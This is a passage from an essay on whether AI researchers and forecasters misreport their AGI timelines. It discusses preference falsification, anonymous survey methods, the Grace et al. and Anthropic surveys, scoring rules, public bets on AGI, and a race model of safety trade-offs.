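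She thinks about how her listeners will treat her and ignores any effect her words may have on the country, since one voice among millions changes almost nothing. A researcher who withholds an early AGI date to avoid starting a race is instead concerned with what his listeners will do.

People therefore speak out at different points. Someone who detests the government will say so after only a few others have, while someone who mildly dislikes it will wait until many have. If nobody is willing to go first, everyone can stay silent indefinitely, even when most want a change.

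Suppose the five researchers at a small laboratory all privately expect AGI within ten years but say it is many decades off because they fear ridicule. Each will say what she thinks once a certain number of the others have done so. Living Economics' *Private Truths and Public Lies* calls these numbers, listed in ascending order, a *threshold sequence*. The table gives the sequences for this laboratory and for a second one whose researchers have the same private views.

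| Researcher | Others she needs, first laboratory | Others she needs, second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 |
| D | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 | 4 |

At first, all ten researchers give a late date. Then researcher A at each laboratory gets tenure, stops worrying about ridicule and says what she thinks. In the first laboratory, B needs only one other person to speak first, so she joins A. That is enough for C, then D, then E, until all five give an early date. In the second, B and C each need two others to speak first and only A has, so no one joins her.

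A journalist who polled the first laboratory before and after would wrongly report that five experts had changed their minds. At the second laboratory, he would find a consensus with one dissenter. Kuran's model also implies that a change in private opinion can create the conditions for a cascade but can't start one by itself. A striking new AI result might convince every researcher at the second laboratory that AGI is even closer, and they could still keep telling the journalist it was decades away.

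Kuran's model fits revolutions better than forecasts in one respect. He assumes that people who support neither side get no reputational reward, so everyone backs one side or the other. But a forecaster who privately expects AGI in 2032 can say 2040 and give up only part of her integrity. Hidden views about AGI may therefore come out gradually, as people move their public dates a few years earlier.

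A bigger difficulty is that the theory can explain almost anything after the fact. An observer can't tell people who sincerely agree from people who are all pretending to agree. In *Now out of Never*, his account of the East European revolutions of 1989, Kuran argues that people who hid their hostility to their governments misled even themselves about how many others shared it. To find out whether AI researchers are also hiding their views, someone has to measure what they privately think.

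### Asking without exposing the respondent

A *list experiment* lets people admit to a view without revealing who holds it. The experimenter gives a random half of the sample four harmless statements and asks only how many they agree with. The other half get the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "AGI will probably arrive by 2030". If the first half agree with 1.8 statements on average and the second half with 2.1, about 30% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

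In *randomised response*, each person tosses a coin in private, says "yes" on heads whatever they believe, and answers truthfully on tails, so nobody else can tell whether a particular "yes" is a truthful answer. If 65% say "yes", about 50 points of that come from heads. The other 15 points come from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of that half hold the view.

Both methods make the estimate less precise. In the coin example, an experimenter would need more than four times as many people to match the precision of a direct question. Both also work best with yes-or-no questions, whereas a timeline is a probability distribution. A simpler design is to randomly assign people to answer either anonymously or under their own names. This relies on respondents trusting the promise of anonymity, but the experimenter can ask for as many probabilities as she likes, and the difference between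 the groups measures the effect of being identified.

A study of Russian opinion gives some idea of how large such effects can be. In *Solid Support or Secret Dissent?* (2022), Chapkovski and Schaub ran an online list experiment with about 3,000 Russians during the invasion of Ukraine. When asked directly, 71% of respondents said they supported the war, while the list experiment estimated support at 61%.

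The gap of ten percentage points between stated and private support is large, but a majority of Russians still supported the war in private. Critics of the war risked prosecution, whereas an AI researcher whose timeline is unpopular risks mockery or perhaps losing a grant, so AI researchers are probably not hiding an entirely different consensus. The comparison is loose, though, because a forecaster can shift a date a little without feeling that she has lied.

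### Predictions that people volunteer

AI Impacts (2015), the group that later ran the large survey of AI researchers, compared predictions people had volunteered in public with survey answers. The median public prediction put human-level AI earlier than the median survey answer did. AI Impacts very roughly estimated the gap at less than a decade, though people sometimes describe it as about a decade.

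It attributed the gap to *publication bias*, meaning that early predictions are more likely to be made, printed and counted. People who expect human-level AI in ten years worry about it more than people who expect it in a hundred, so they talk about it more, and publishers prefer alarming books. People also tend to state beliefs they think others don't share. For example, "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", but probably few people conclude from this that most of the public believes in homeopathy. This tendency should favour very late predictions as well as very early ones.

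Some of the bias arises when researchers collect the predictions. The futurist Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. An earlier collection of AI predictions counted Kurzweil's side of the bet as a forecast, but not Kapor's.

Another example from AI Impacts shows how large this effect could be. In it, ten people write books about the year 2050, and each expects AI in a different decade of the 21st century. The five who expect it before 2050 mention it, and the others have no reason to. The median prediction in the books is therefore about 2025, which is 25 years earlier than the median for all ten writers, about 2050, even though every writer was honest.

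So the gap AI Impacts found is not evidence of falsification. If anything, it counts against the idea that ridicule discourages people from predicting early dates in public, because that would make public predictions later than survey answers. Ridicule might still have some effect that the other biases outweigh. Surveys also cannot remove every bias, since people who are optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers.

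AI Impacts inferred the size of the bias from the gap between surveys and public statements, because it knew of no other reason for the two to differ. The wording of the questions is another possible reason.

### How much the question moves the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al.) randomly gave each of its 2,778 respondents one of two kinds of question about timing. Half gave the years by which they thought a milestone had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. The other half gave the probability that it would be reached within fixed numbers of years, usually 10, 20 and 50. For machines that outperform humans at every task, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years, and the second group's within 34.

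The two question formats produced dates of about 2040 and 2057 for the same milestone, from similar researchers surveyed in the same months. Respondents were randomly assigned to a format, so neither expertise nor selection can explain the difference. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, and they weight the two equally in their headline estimate of 2047.

This 17-year effect is larger than the gap between public predictions and surveys. People who volunteer a prediction usually name a year, as the respondents who gave earlier answers did. If some of the surveys AI Impacts used had asked for probabilities by fixed years, they would have produced later dates even from the people who made the public predictions.

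The survey's other large gap, between 2047 for all tasks and 2116 for all occupations, is harder to explain. Sarma and colleagues' deployment explanation is doubtful, because the instructions for both milestones were to "think feasibility, not adoption", and a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. Some respondents may have ignored the instructions. Those asked about occupations had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of hard cases may have made full automation seem further off. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap.

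The date for all tasks moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, after moving only one year in the previous six. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out in between, so many researchers had good reason to change their minds. Talk of human-level AI may also have become more respectable. The dates for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average, which would fit a change in what researchers felt able to say about human-level AI. But most of those tasks were already expected soon, so their dates had less room to move. And under Kuran's model, people have little reason to falsify an answer that nobody will connect with them.

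Grace and colleagues also asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing. A majority thought they disagreed moderately (46%) or a lot (10%). That matters because, in Kuran's model, people decide whether to speak by guessing what others will say. The figures don't show whether these respondents thought their colleagues' dates were too early or too late, so they can't be used to predict the direction of any falsification.

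*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses a larger survey that did not ask for dates. In the summer of 2024, 4,260 researchers answered it, over three quarters of them at universities or research organisations. O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey's framing undermines its value, because it presents researchers as having special insight into the future and hides how uncertain and varied their views are. This is a fair warning about headlines, though Grace and colleagues did publish the wide spread of individual forecasts.

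When O'Donovan and colleagues asked researchers what one thing about AI worried them most, only 3% named existential risks. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. These results are compatible, because a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry most about malicious use or misinformation, which were among the most common answers. Someone can also expect AGI by 2030 and worry most about jobs, so the newer survey provides little evidence about whether the AGI dates researchers give in public are sincere. It suggests, however, that the few people who dominate the public debate are unrepresentative in what they emphasise.

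### Anthropic's staff and the American public

In August 2026, Anthropic asked its employees and the US public mostly the same questions about AI. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) report in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half the staff thought that by then AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work, compared with 5% of US workers.

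*2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the survey, describes how Anthropic ran it. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from across all its departments. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted their answers to match the population. Only the public could answer "don't know", and between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question. Sacher and colleagues excluded these responses. If they had counted them as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the share of the public expecting one would have fallen from 39% to between 31% and 34%. Excluding them therefore made the gap between employees and the public look smaller.

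The public is hardly sceptical. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model. The median US adult's answers implied growth of 5.4% in 2030, far above the country's usual rate, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. In a repeat poll in September, the share of the public expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose from 39% to 44%.

Different definitions can't explain much of a gap between people who answered the same question, though "Nobel-level" may mean more to a biologist than to a bus driver. Definitions matter even less for the figures about respondents' own work, and those jobs differ. Anthropic employees work mostly at computers, while US workers include nurses and roofers, so both groups could be right about how much of their own work AI will do.

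Employees have also seen more of what AI can do. The two groups largely agreed about its present abilities, but 59% of staff said AI cut the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of the US adults who use it at work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August interactive AI agents at the company worked six times as many hours as employees did. Sacher and colleagues think this kind of experience explains the difference in expectations better than rival theories of the labour market do.

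However, people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to apply to Anthropic, which makes the effect of experience hard to distinguish from selection. Surveying new employees on their first day and again a year later could help separate the two. A large first-day gap between their views and the public's would suggest selection, while a gap that grew over the year would suggest experience or conformity.

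Falsification could also contribute, since an employee may want to sound enthusiastic in her employer's poll, especially if she suspects that someone could trace her answer. But in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, with about equally strong links. Employees who were only trying to please the company might have played that link down. Experts and the public also differ well beyond Anthropic. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds wide gaps between experts' and the public's expectations of how AI will affect employment, the economy and healthcare.

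The 91% figure can't show whether staff believe the company's forecast of powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027, because an employee who expected a Nobel-level discovery in 2029 would also have agreed with the statement.

### Pressure in both directions

The pressures on a researcher depend on where she works. In 2019, the respectable view in academia was that AGI was far off, as Jessica Taylor's critics pointed out. A trace of that attitude appears in O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, where 5% of researchers named hype as their greatest worry. One complained of people behaving "as if we lived in a sci-fi movie". A junior academic who expects AGI by 2030 might reasonably keep quiet around colleagues like these.

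At an AI company, the same woman might feel pressure to name an earlier date than she believes. Her colleagues expect fast progress, her shares may be worth more if it happens, and a long timeline can sound like a lack of commitment. But pressure from colleagues does not always make people misreport their beliefs. Eli Lifland's median moved towards those of the people around him, but as far as anyone can tell, he believed the new date.

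Academics and company staff need to be analyzed separately. If academics give later dates in public than they privately believe, and company staff give earlier ones, a survey that pools the two groups could find no difference between public and private views even though both groups were falsifying theirs.

The surveys described here varied who answered and how the questions were worded, but they did not compare the same researchers' named and anonymous answers. A study could test the effect of anonymity by randomly assigning each researcher to answer either anonymously or by name. Asking each person both ways could hide a difference, because someone who has just given a date anonymously may repeat it under their own name to stay consistent.

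An experimenter could recruit academics and company researchers who agree in advance that their forecasts may appear under their names. She would tell a random third of each group that she would publish their answers with their names, and another third that nobody could identify them. The remaining third would give their names only to her, knowing that she would later check their accuracy. She would then give everyone the same definition of AGI and ask by what year they think there is a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that it will exist.

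The last group, academics whose identities only the experimenter knows, is included because people may think harder when they have to stand by an answer. If named academics gave later dates than anonymous ones, the reason might be care rather than fear. Care would be the better explanation if the last group answered like the named academics, while the effect of the audience would be the better explanation if it answered like the anonymous ones. Paying people for accuracy could also encourage care, though it raises problems of its own.

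She would need about 390 people in each of the six groups, or roughly 2,350 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference in the share who expect AGI by, say, 2035. Grace and colleagues recruited more than that, but finding almost 1,200 company researchers would be difficult because their employers might not let them take part. The people most afraid of being named would also refuse to join, so the experiment would probably underestimate how much researchers hide. She could estimate the size of this underestimate by offering those who refused a short anonymous survey and comparing their dates with everyone else's.

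## Bets and scoring rules as tests of sincerity

Anonymity removes one reason to misreport a date, but it doesn't give forecasters a reason to think hard about the answer. Making them pay when they are wrong can encourage both careful thought and honest reporting. But the payments have to be large compared with whatever else forecasters gain from their forecasts, and AGI is an unusually bad subject for such payments.

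### Paying for honest probabilities

A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts so that a forecaster expects the best score by reporting what she believes. The *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 scores 0.64 if it does and 0.04 if it doesn't.

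The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to the outcome that occurred, and higher scores are better. A forecast of a 20% chance of AGI by 2030 scores −1.61 if AGI arrives by then and −0.22 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gave AGI a probability of zero and then saw it arrive would get a Brier score of 1, the worst possible, and a logarithmic score of minus infinity, which no later forecasts could offset.

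A forecaster who believes an event has probability *p* gets her best expected Brier score by reporting *p*.

- Her expected score is *p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*², which equals (*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).
- Her report doesn't affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*r* − *p*)² is smallest when *r* = *p*.

The proof assumes that she cares only about her score. Suppose that a higher stated probability also brings in money from investors or donors, at *k* dollars per unit of probability, and that she pays a penalty of *S* dollars times her Brier score. She then maximizes *kr* − *S*(*r* − *p*)² by reporting *p* + *k*/(2*S*), or 1 if that exceeds 1.

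If she believes 0.2 and *k* is $10,000, she will report 0.7 when *S* is also $10,000, because the exaggeration earns her $5,000 and adds only $2,500 to her expected penalty. When *S* is $100,000, she will report 0.25. To keep the exaggeration to one percentage point, *S* has to be fifty times *k*. For a founder who could raise an extra $1 million for every percentage point, *S* would have to be $5 billion.

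Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve this. With *k* and *S* both at $10,000, the logarithmic score would lead her to report about 0.45, which is closer to her belief but still more than double it.

A listener who knew *k* and *S* could subtract *k*/(2*S*) from her report and recover what she believes. This improves on cheap talk, where exaggeration carries no penalty. But outsiders rarely know what an AI executive gains from sounding more confident, and the subtraction no longer recovers her belief once the report reaches 100%.

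### Why ordinary bets on AGI fail

A forecast also can't be scored until its outcome is known, and Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AGI forecasting. Bets have the same problem, and they reveal less than scored forecasts, since accepting an even bet shows only that someone puts her chance of winning above 50%.

A forecaster's bets may not show what she believes about AGI, because AGI could change what money is worth. If it makes everyone rich, another $10,000 will hardly matter to her, and if it kills everyone, she can't collect. Suppose she expects a dollar to be worth half as much to her after AGI as it would be without it. She should refuse an even-money bet that AGI will arrive unless she thinks the probability is above two-thirds.

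The long wait is another difficulty for a forecaster who bets on AGI timelines. Her opponent may die, go broke or forget before the bet is settled, and in the meantime she could have invested the money or given it away.

The two sides also have to agree on what counts as winning. Bryan Caplan, an economist who doubts that AI will do anything dramatic soon, describes one solution in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*. As the sceptic, he judges the bet himself, and he owes Karnofsky $5,000 if he finds it plausible that the world economy has changed on a specified scale in any year up to 2044. Karnofsky therefore has to trust him a good deal.

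Vasco Grilo, a sceptic of short timelines, met all these difficulties in January 2025. In *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025), he offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that the forecasting website Metaculus would not recognise superintelligent AI by the end of 2028. Metaculus's definition required AI to match the best humans at any task people could do in 2021, including professional sport and serving food, so someone who expected AI to take over office work by 2027 could sensibly decline the bet. One reader pointed out that the question might never resolve cleanly, because it also depended on a vague earlier milestone called "weak AGI". Another thought superintelligence would probably kill him, so he would owe $10,000 if he lost but probably wouldn't live to spend his winnings if he won.

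### Paying the pessimist first

The usual answer to that last objection is for the sceptic to pay first. Suppose a believer in AGI receives $100 today and must repay $200 in four years if AGI has not arrived. At 5% interest, a guaranteed payment of $200 in four years is worth $200/1.05⁴, or about $165, today. If *p* is her probability that AGI arrives by then, she should accept if $100 is more than (1 − *p*) × $165, which requires *p* to be above about 39%. At 20% she would lose about $32 on average, and at 50% she would gain about $18.

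The threshold depends heavily on the interest rate. Receiving $100 now and repaying $200 in four years amounts to borrowing at 19% a year. Someone who would otherwise borrow on a credit card at a higher rate should accept the bet even if she is certain that AGI won't come.

The best-known bet of this kind is a poor test of beliefs about AGI timelines. In January 2017, Caplan paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI outside human control has not ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan, 2017). Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface, so Yudkowsky could lose even if AGI arrived in 2028 and transformed the economy.

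Caplan saw his bet with Yudkowsky mainly as a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%. The economist Scott Sumner asked how it differed from any other loan, apart from the publicity. Yudkowsky warned that it did "not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance". He had just lost two bets worth thousands of dollars while Caplan kept winning bets, and he half-jokingly wanted to use Caplan's luck to keep humanity alive.

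Greg Colbourn, a supporter of the campaign group PauseAI, has made two similar bets with higher stakes for their length. In the first, described in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, and Colbourn must pay back €20,000, adjusted for inflation, in January 2028 if he or any of his heirs are still alive at the end of 2027. In the second, announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan, 2026), Caplan paid Colbourn $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030.

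Colbourn put the chance that he would not have to repay Grilo because of doom at about 50%. On Grilo's assumption that investments return 5% a year after inflation, the bet favours Colbourn if that chance is above 40%, so taking it was consistent with his stated belief. But he also expected his own investments to more than double by the repayment date, in which case the bet would have favoured him even without any risk of doom.

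A critic told Colbourn that he could have borrowed the money more cheaply. He replied that banks would not lend to him because he had no stable income, and that his main motive was signalling. He would count the bet as a win if it persuaded even one more person to take the danger as seriously as he did. Another critic thought it slightly bad to present a bet as a test of beliefs when its real purpose was publicity. I think the critic has a point, though Colbourn was open about his purpose. Publicity corresponds to *k* in the earlier calculation, so a campaigner may gain enough from it to bet on a date he doesn't quite believe.

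### Bets on things people can measure

Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor tried to avoid a dispute over their 2029 Turing test bet by writing the rules in advance. Under the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002), three judges will each exchange text messages with a computer and three people, for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four for humanness, and the computer's median rank must be at least as high as those of two of the three people. In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. A machine could pass and still be unable to do most jobs, so his victory would not show that AGI had arrived.

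Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet with a broader test in December 2024. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists its ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage picks. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus picks. A panel of judges will decide the outcome, and may find it difficult to judge whether books are "Pulitzer-caliber" and screenplays "Oscar-caliber".

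At those odds, Brundage should want to be at least 91% confident. But both men promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the bet only decides who chooses the charities. If Brundage likes Marcus's charities nearly as much as his own, he risks very little. The odds are even weaker evidence of what Marcus believes, because he would come out ahead on average with any chance of winning above 9%. Both men warn readers not to infer his beliefs from the odds.

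An early forecast on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. According to *2025 in AI predictions*, he also predicted that no single system would complete more than four of the bet's tasks by the end of 2025. AI has since solved at least one famous mathematical problem, so the early forecast is now a poor guide to who will win.

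Other bettors use economic statistics instead of AGI. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) records an August 2026 bet in which the philosopher William MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 against $240,000 from the economist Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho. MacAskill's side wins if inflation-adjusted US output per person rises at least 15% above its previous peak within a year, in any quarter up to the end of 2033. Growth is measured from the peak so that a rebound from a recession doesn't count. The population figure must include only humans, in case official statistics ever start counting AI systems as people.

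These odds favour MacAskill's side if the chance of such growth is above 20%. If his side expects money to be worth half as much to them after that growth, the chance must be above 33%. Nobody has put the money in escrow, so only concern for their reputations would make the losers pay.

| Expects more from AI | Sceptic | First side wins if | Decided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | Kapor | A computer passes their Turing test | End of 2029 |
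| Yudkowsky | Caplan | Uncontrolled AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 |
| Colbourn | Grilo | Colbourn and all his heirs are dead | End of 2027 |
| Brundage | Marcus | AI can do eight of ten tasks | End of 2027 |
| Colbourn | Caplan | Uncontrolled AI ends the world | 1 January 2030 |
| MacAskill, Albanie and Cohen | Moll and Ho | US output per person jumps 15% | End of 2033 |

All six bets were still open in early December 2026.

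A bet on an economic measure is easier to settle, but it may test a different belief. In May 2025, the forecaster David Manheim staked $1,000 against Grilo's $2,000 that US unemployment would average more than 8% in 2027. In the comments on *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$* (Grilo, 2025), Manheim explained that his pessimism came partly from AI and partly from the risk of an ordinary recession, so he could win for reasons unrelated to AI. He also considered the terms close to fair and mostly wanted his view on record. A reader objected that bets are more informative when both sides expect to make a good profit.

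In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Scott Alexander that the US economy would still be "normal" three years later. He chose economic indicators because he thought "fuzzy terms like AGI" let people move the goalposts, as Kling reports in *AI and the Economy*. To win, deBoer needs all 17 of his conditions to hold on 14 February 2029. He could still win if unemployment reached 18% and the economy grew by a third. But he would lose if any one occupational category lost half its jobs, so if narrow occupations count, job losses among translators alone could make him lose. Traders on Manifold's *Would Freddie deBoer win his proposed bet with Scott Alexander?* gave him a 61% chance, while one commenter refused to trade because he thought neither result would mean much.

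### Scoring people before anyone knows the answer

Some methods can score people's answers before AGI arrives by comparing them with other people's answers. In *reciprocal scoring*, forecasters earn more the closer they are to a separate group's median forecast. If they expect that group's members to be well informed and trying hard, and can't communicate with them, their best guess at the group's median is often their own best estimate of the truth.

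Ezra Karger, Joshua Monrad, Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock tested the method in 2021. On questions whose answers could later be checked, it produced forecasts about as accurate as those from an ordinary scoring rule. Two separate groups of skilled forecasters used it to estimate how many lives various COVID policies would save, and reached similar figures.

Reciprocal scoring works less well for someone who disagrees with everyone else. If she privately expects AGI by 2030 and knows that the other group expects it in 2060, she earns more by predicting 2060. If the other group is hiding its views, she earns more by predicting what its members will say than what they think. Reciprocal scoring could therefore reinforce the kind of false consensus that Kuran describes. An organiser can reduce the damage by asking separately for her own forecast, but she earns nothing for it.

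The *Bayesian truth serum*, published by the psychologist Dražen Prelec in 2004, is a scoring rule designed for private opinions. Each person answers a question and predicts how others will answer it. Part of the score rewards accurate predictions, and the rest rewards giving an answer that is more common than people predicted.

Suppose 30% of researchers say they expect AGI by 2035, but on average they had predicted that only 20% would. Each person who said yes earns the logarithm of 0.30/0.20, or 0.41. Each person who said no earns the logarithm of 0.70/0.80, or −0.13. (The full formula uses a geometric average of the predictions.)

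Rewarding answers that prove more common than the group predicted encourages honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. A researcher who expects AGI by 2035 will usually guess that this view is more common than her colleagues realise, so she expects "yes" to score well. Prelec proved that if everyone else in a large group is honest, she does best by being honest too. The proof assumes that people who hold the same opinion make the same predictions about the group. That is doubtful when some work at AI companies and others at universities where hardly anyone expects AGI soon.

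Experimental results for the truth serum are encouraging. In 2012, Leslie John, George Loewenstein and Prelec published a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists about dubious research practices. The researchers told some of them that a donation to charity would depend on how truthful their answers were, as scored by the truth serum. In that group, 1.7% admitted falsifying data, compared with 0.6% of the others. They may have been responding to the message that honesty mattered rather than to the formula, which few people would work through.

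Ray Weaver and Prelec addressed that doubt in 2013. They asked people which brand names and scientific terms they recognised, but the researchers had invented a third of the items. People paid according to the truth serum claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items, even when the experimenters also paid them to exaggerate. People who received the payments without any explanation also became more honest as the survey went on.

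An AI company employee with a reason to name an early date is in a similar situation, although a few dollars for a survey is too little to offset shares worth millions. The truth serum would be most useful in an anonymous survey of such employees, where nobody gains anything by exaggerating. Even then, it would only show their beliefs, which could all be wrong.

### What a refusal shows

After failing to interest several prominent people in his bets, Grilo concluded that they probably didn't believe in short timelines. But his own calculations suggest that they could have believed in short timelines and still had good reason to decline. Suppose someone thought she had an 80% chance of being paid if superintelligence arrived by the end of 2028, and a 100% chance of having to pay if it didn't. To accept even odds, she would need to be at least 56% confident that it would arrive by then. If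 she also expected money to be worth half as much to her afterwards, she would need to be 71% confident. Few people claimed to be that sure in January 2025. Even Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI, a lower bar than superintelligence, was around 2027 or 2028.

Grilo offered to move the deadline to suit each person, which partly answers this objection. But people turn down bets even when they like the odds. Thomas Kwa thought there was more than a 25% chance that the world's energy use would grow by a quarter in a single year before 2035. Grilo offered him $12,000 against $4,000 on roughly those terms. Kwa agreed that the bet favoured him but declined. He thought financial markets would probably offer better odds on something so unlikely, and that a few hundred dollars was enough to start a good discussion.

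Refusing a bet is weak evidence of insincerity. Suppose one in ten sincere believers accepts such bets and no insincere speaker does. A listener who thought a speaker was 50% likely to be sincere should lower that to 47% when she refuses. He should lower it much further if she claims to be 90% sure of AGI by 2028 and rejects a bet at even odds, paid in advance, for an amount she could easily afford.

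The size of the bet matters too. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you're wrong* (2022), Wadhwa and Marcus challenged Musk to bet on his suggestion that AGI would arrive by 2029, and he didn't accept. $500,000 is so little to one of the richest people in the world that neither accepting nor declining would reveal much about what he believed.

An offer to bet can also be evidence that a forecaster is sincere even when the forecast is badly wrong. The programmer Victor Taelin was willing to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025. He defined AGI as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant as well as he could. *2025 in AI predictions* marks the prediction as false.

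### Savings, careers and data centres

People's life choices may reveal more about their actual timelines than a bet does, because the stakes are larger and people usually aren't trying to impress anyone. The most informative choices are those that would be mistakes if AGI were twenty years away.

Caplan has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and he thinks they would if they took their own view seriously. This is a reasonable challenge to someone nearly certain of doom by 2030, but a poor one to most people who worry about AI. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years justifies paying only about one percentage point more in interest each year, which would hardly change how much anyone borrows. Many people who feared nuclear war in the 1960s kept paying into their pensions without being hypocrites. A pessimist may also prefer to spend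 her money on preventing the disaster.

Savings are also hard to interpret because two people who sincerely expect AGI in 2030 may expect different effects from it. Someone who expects AGI to make everybody rich has less need to save, while someone who expects it to destroy her job but enrich shareholders should save as much as she can. A person's savings are informative only if she has explained her reasons, as Kokotajlo did in his 2024 remark about needing money within three years.

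Career choices are better evidence, though they don't always show when someone expects AGI. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. He expected to lose shares that he estimated were about 85% of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let departing staff keep theirs. This is strong evidence that he wasn't warning people about AI for the money, but he might have done the same if he had expected AGI in 2040. Holly Elmore watched people abandon projects that would have peaked in 2029. Their choice is better evidence about dates, since it made little sense unless they expected AGI before then.

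Taking a job at an AI company is much weaker evidence of a belief in early AGI. The pay is excellent whether or not AGI arrives, and someone who expects it in 2050 could still find the work interesting.

Sarma and colleagues treat AI companies' investments as informed bets by people with "skin in the game". The companies certainly have more money at stake than a good quotation is worth. But a data centre can pay for itself by running chatbots and coding tools, so a company that expects strong demand for AI can justify building one without expecting AGI by any particular year. Companies may also build because they fear falling behind their rivals. And executives invest shareholders' money, so they may stand to make a fortune if AGI arrives while risking only their jobs.

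A company's contracts can reveal more about its timelines when their value depends on AGI. Until April 2026, OpenAI could have stopped sharing revenue with Microsoft once an independent panel confirmed that it had achieved AGI. It then agreed to keep paying through 2030 whatever its technology achieved. If OpenAI had been sure that AGI was a few months away, it should have demanded a lot in return for giving up the right to stop paying. Outsiders can't tell how much of what it received was for that concession. The panel might also have been slow to agree that AGI had arrived, so the right may have been worth little even to someone who expected AGI that year.

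## Whether talk of early dates speeds up the race

Public talk of early AGI dates may strengthen the fear of falling behind that leads some companies to build data centres. Researchers who keep quiet about short timelines to avoid a race worry that if someone announces that AGI is near, listeners will conclude that a rival company or country may soon have it. Those listeners would then spend more to get there first and take fewer precautions. The announcement may not have this effect, because listeners may not believe it, may not think any rival is close, or may already be going as fast as they can.

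### What six months of caution costs

Suppose a laboratory could finish its AGI now or spend six more months testing it. If a rival is expected to succeed in T years on average, and its chance of succeeding is the same in every month until it does, the chance that it succeeds within those six months is 1 − e^(−0.5/T). That is about 5% when T is ten and 22% when T is two.

Suppose also that the testing would cut the laboratory's own risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, and that the laboratory considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. It then wants to maximise its chance of succeeding safely.

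| Rival's mean wait | Chance of being overtaken in six months | Safe success without testing | Safe success with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 5% | 80% | 86% |
| 4 years | 12% | 80% | 79% |
| 2 years | 22% | 80% | 70% |

The laboratory should test if it thinks the rival is ten years away, but not if it thinks the rival is two years away. So an earlier date can make a developer less careful even if its opinion of the danger hasn't changed. But if the laboratory considered the rival's success half as good as its own, testing would still be barely worthwhile with the rival two years away.

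This calculation uses the date when the rival would build AGI, whereas a public forecast usually gives a date for AGI without saying who will build it. A laboratory that is sure it is three years ahead has little reason to hurry even if AGI is near. Assuming a constant rate also exaggerates the danger from a rival that is visibly a year behind, since that rival could hardly catch up in six months.

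### Two models of a race

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety competing AI teams would give up. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. When µ is large, capability affects who wins more than cutting safety does. *Enmity* ranges from 0, when a team doesn't mind who wins, to 1, when it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

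The table applies their formulas to two teams with the maximum enmity.

| What each team knows | Risk of disaster, µ = 1 | µ = 2 | µ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% | 15% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% | 30% |

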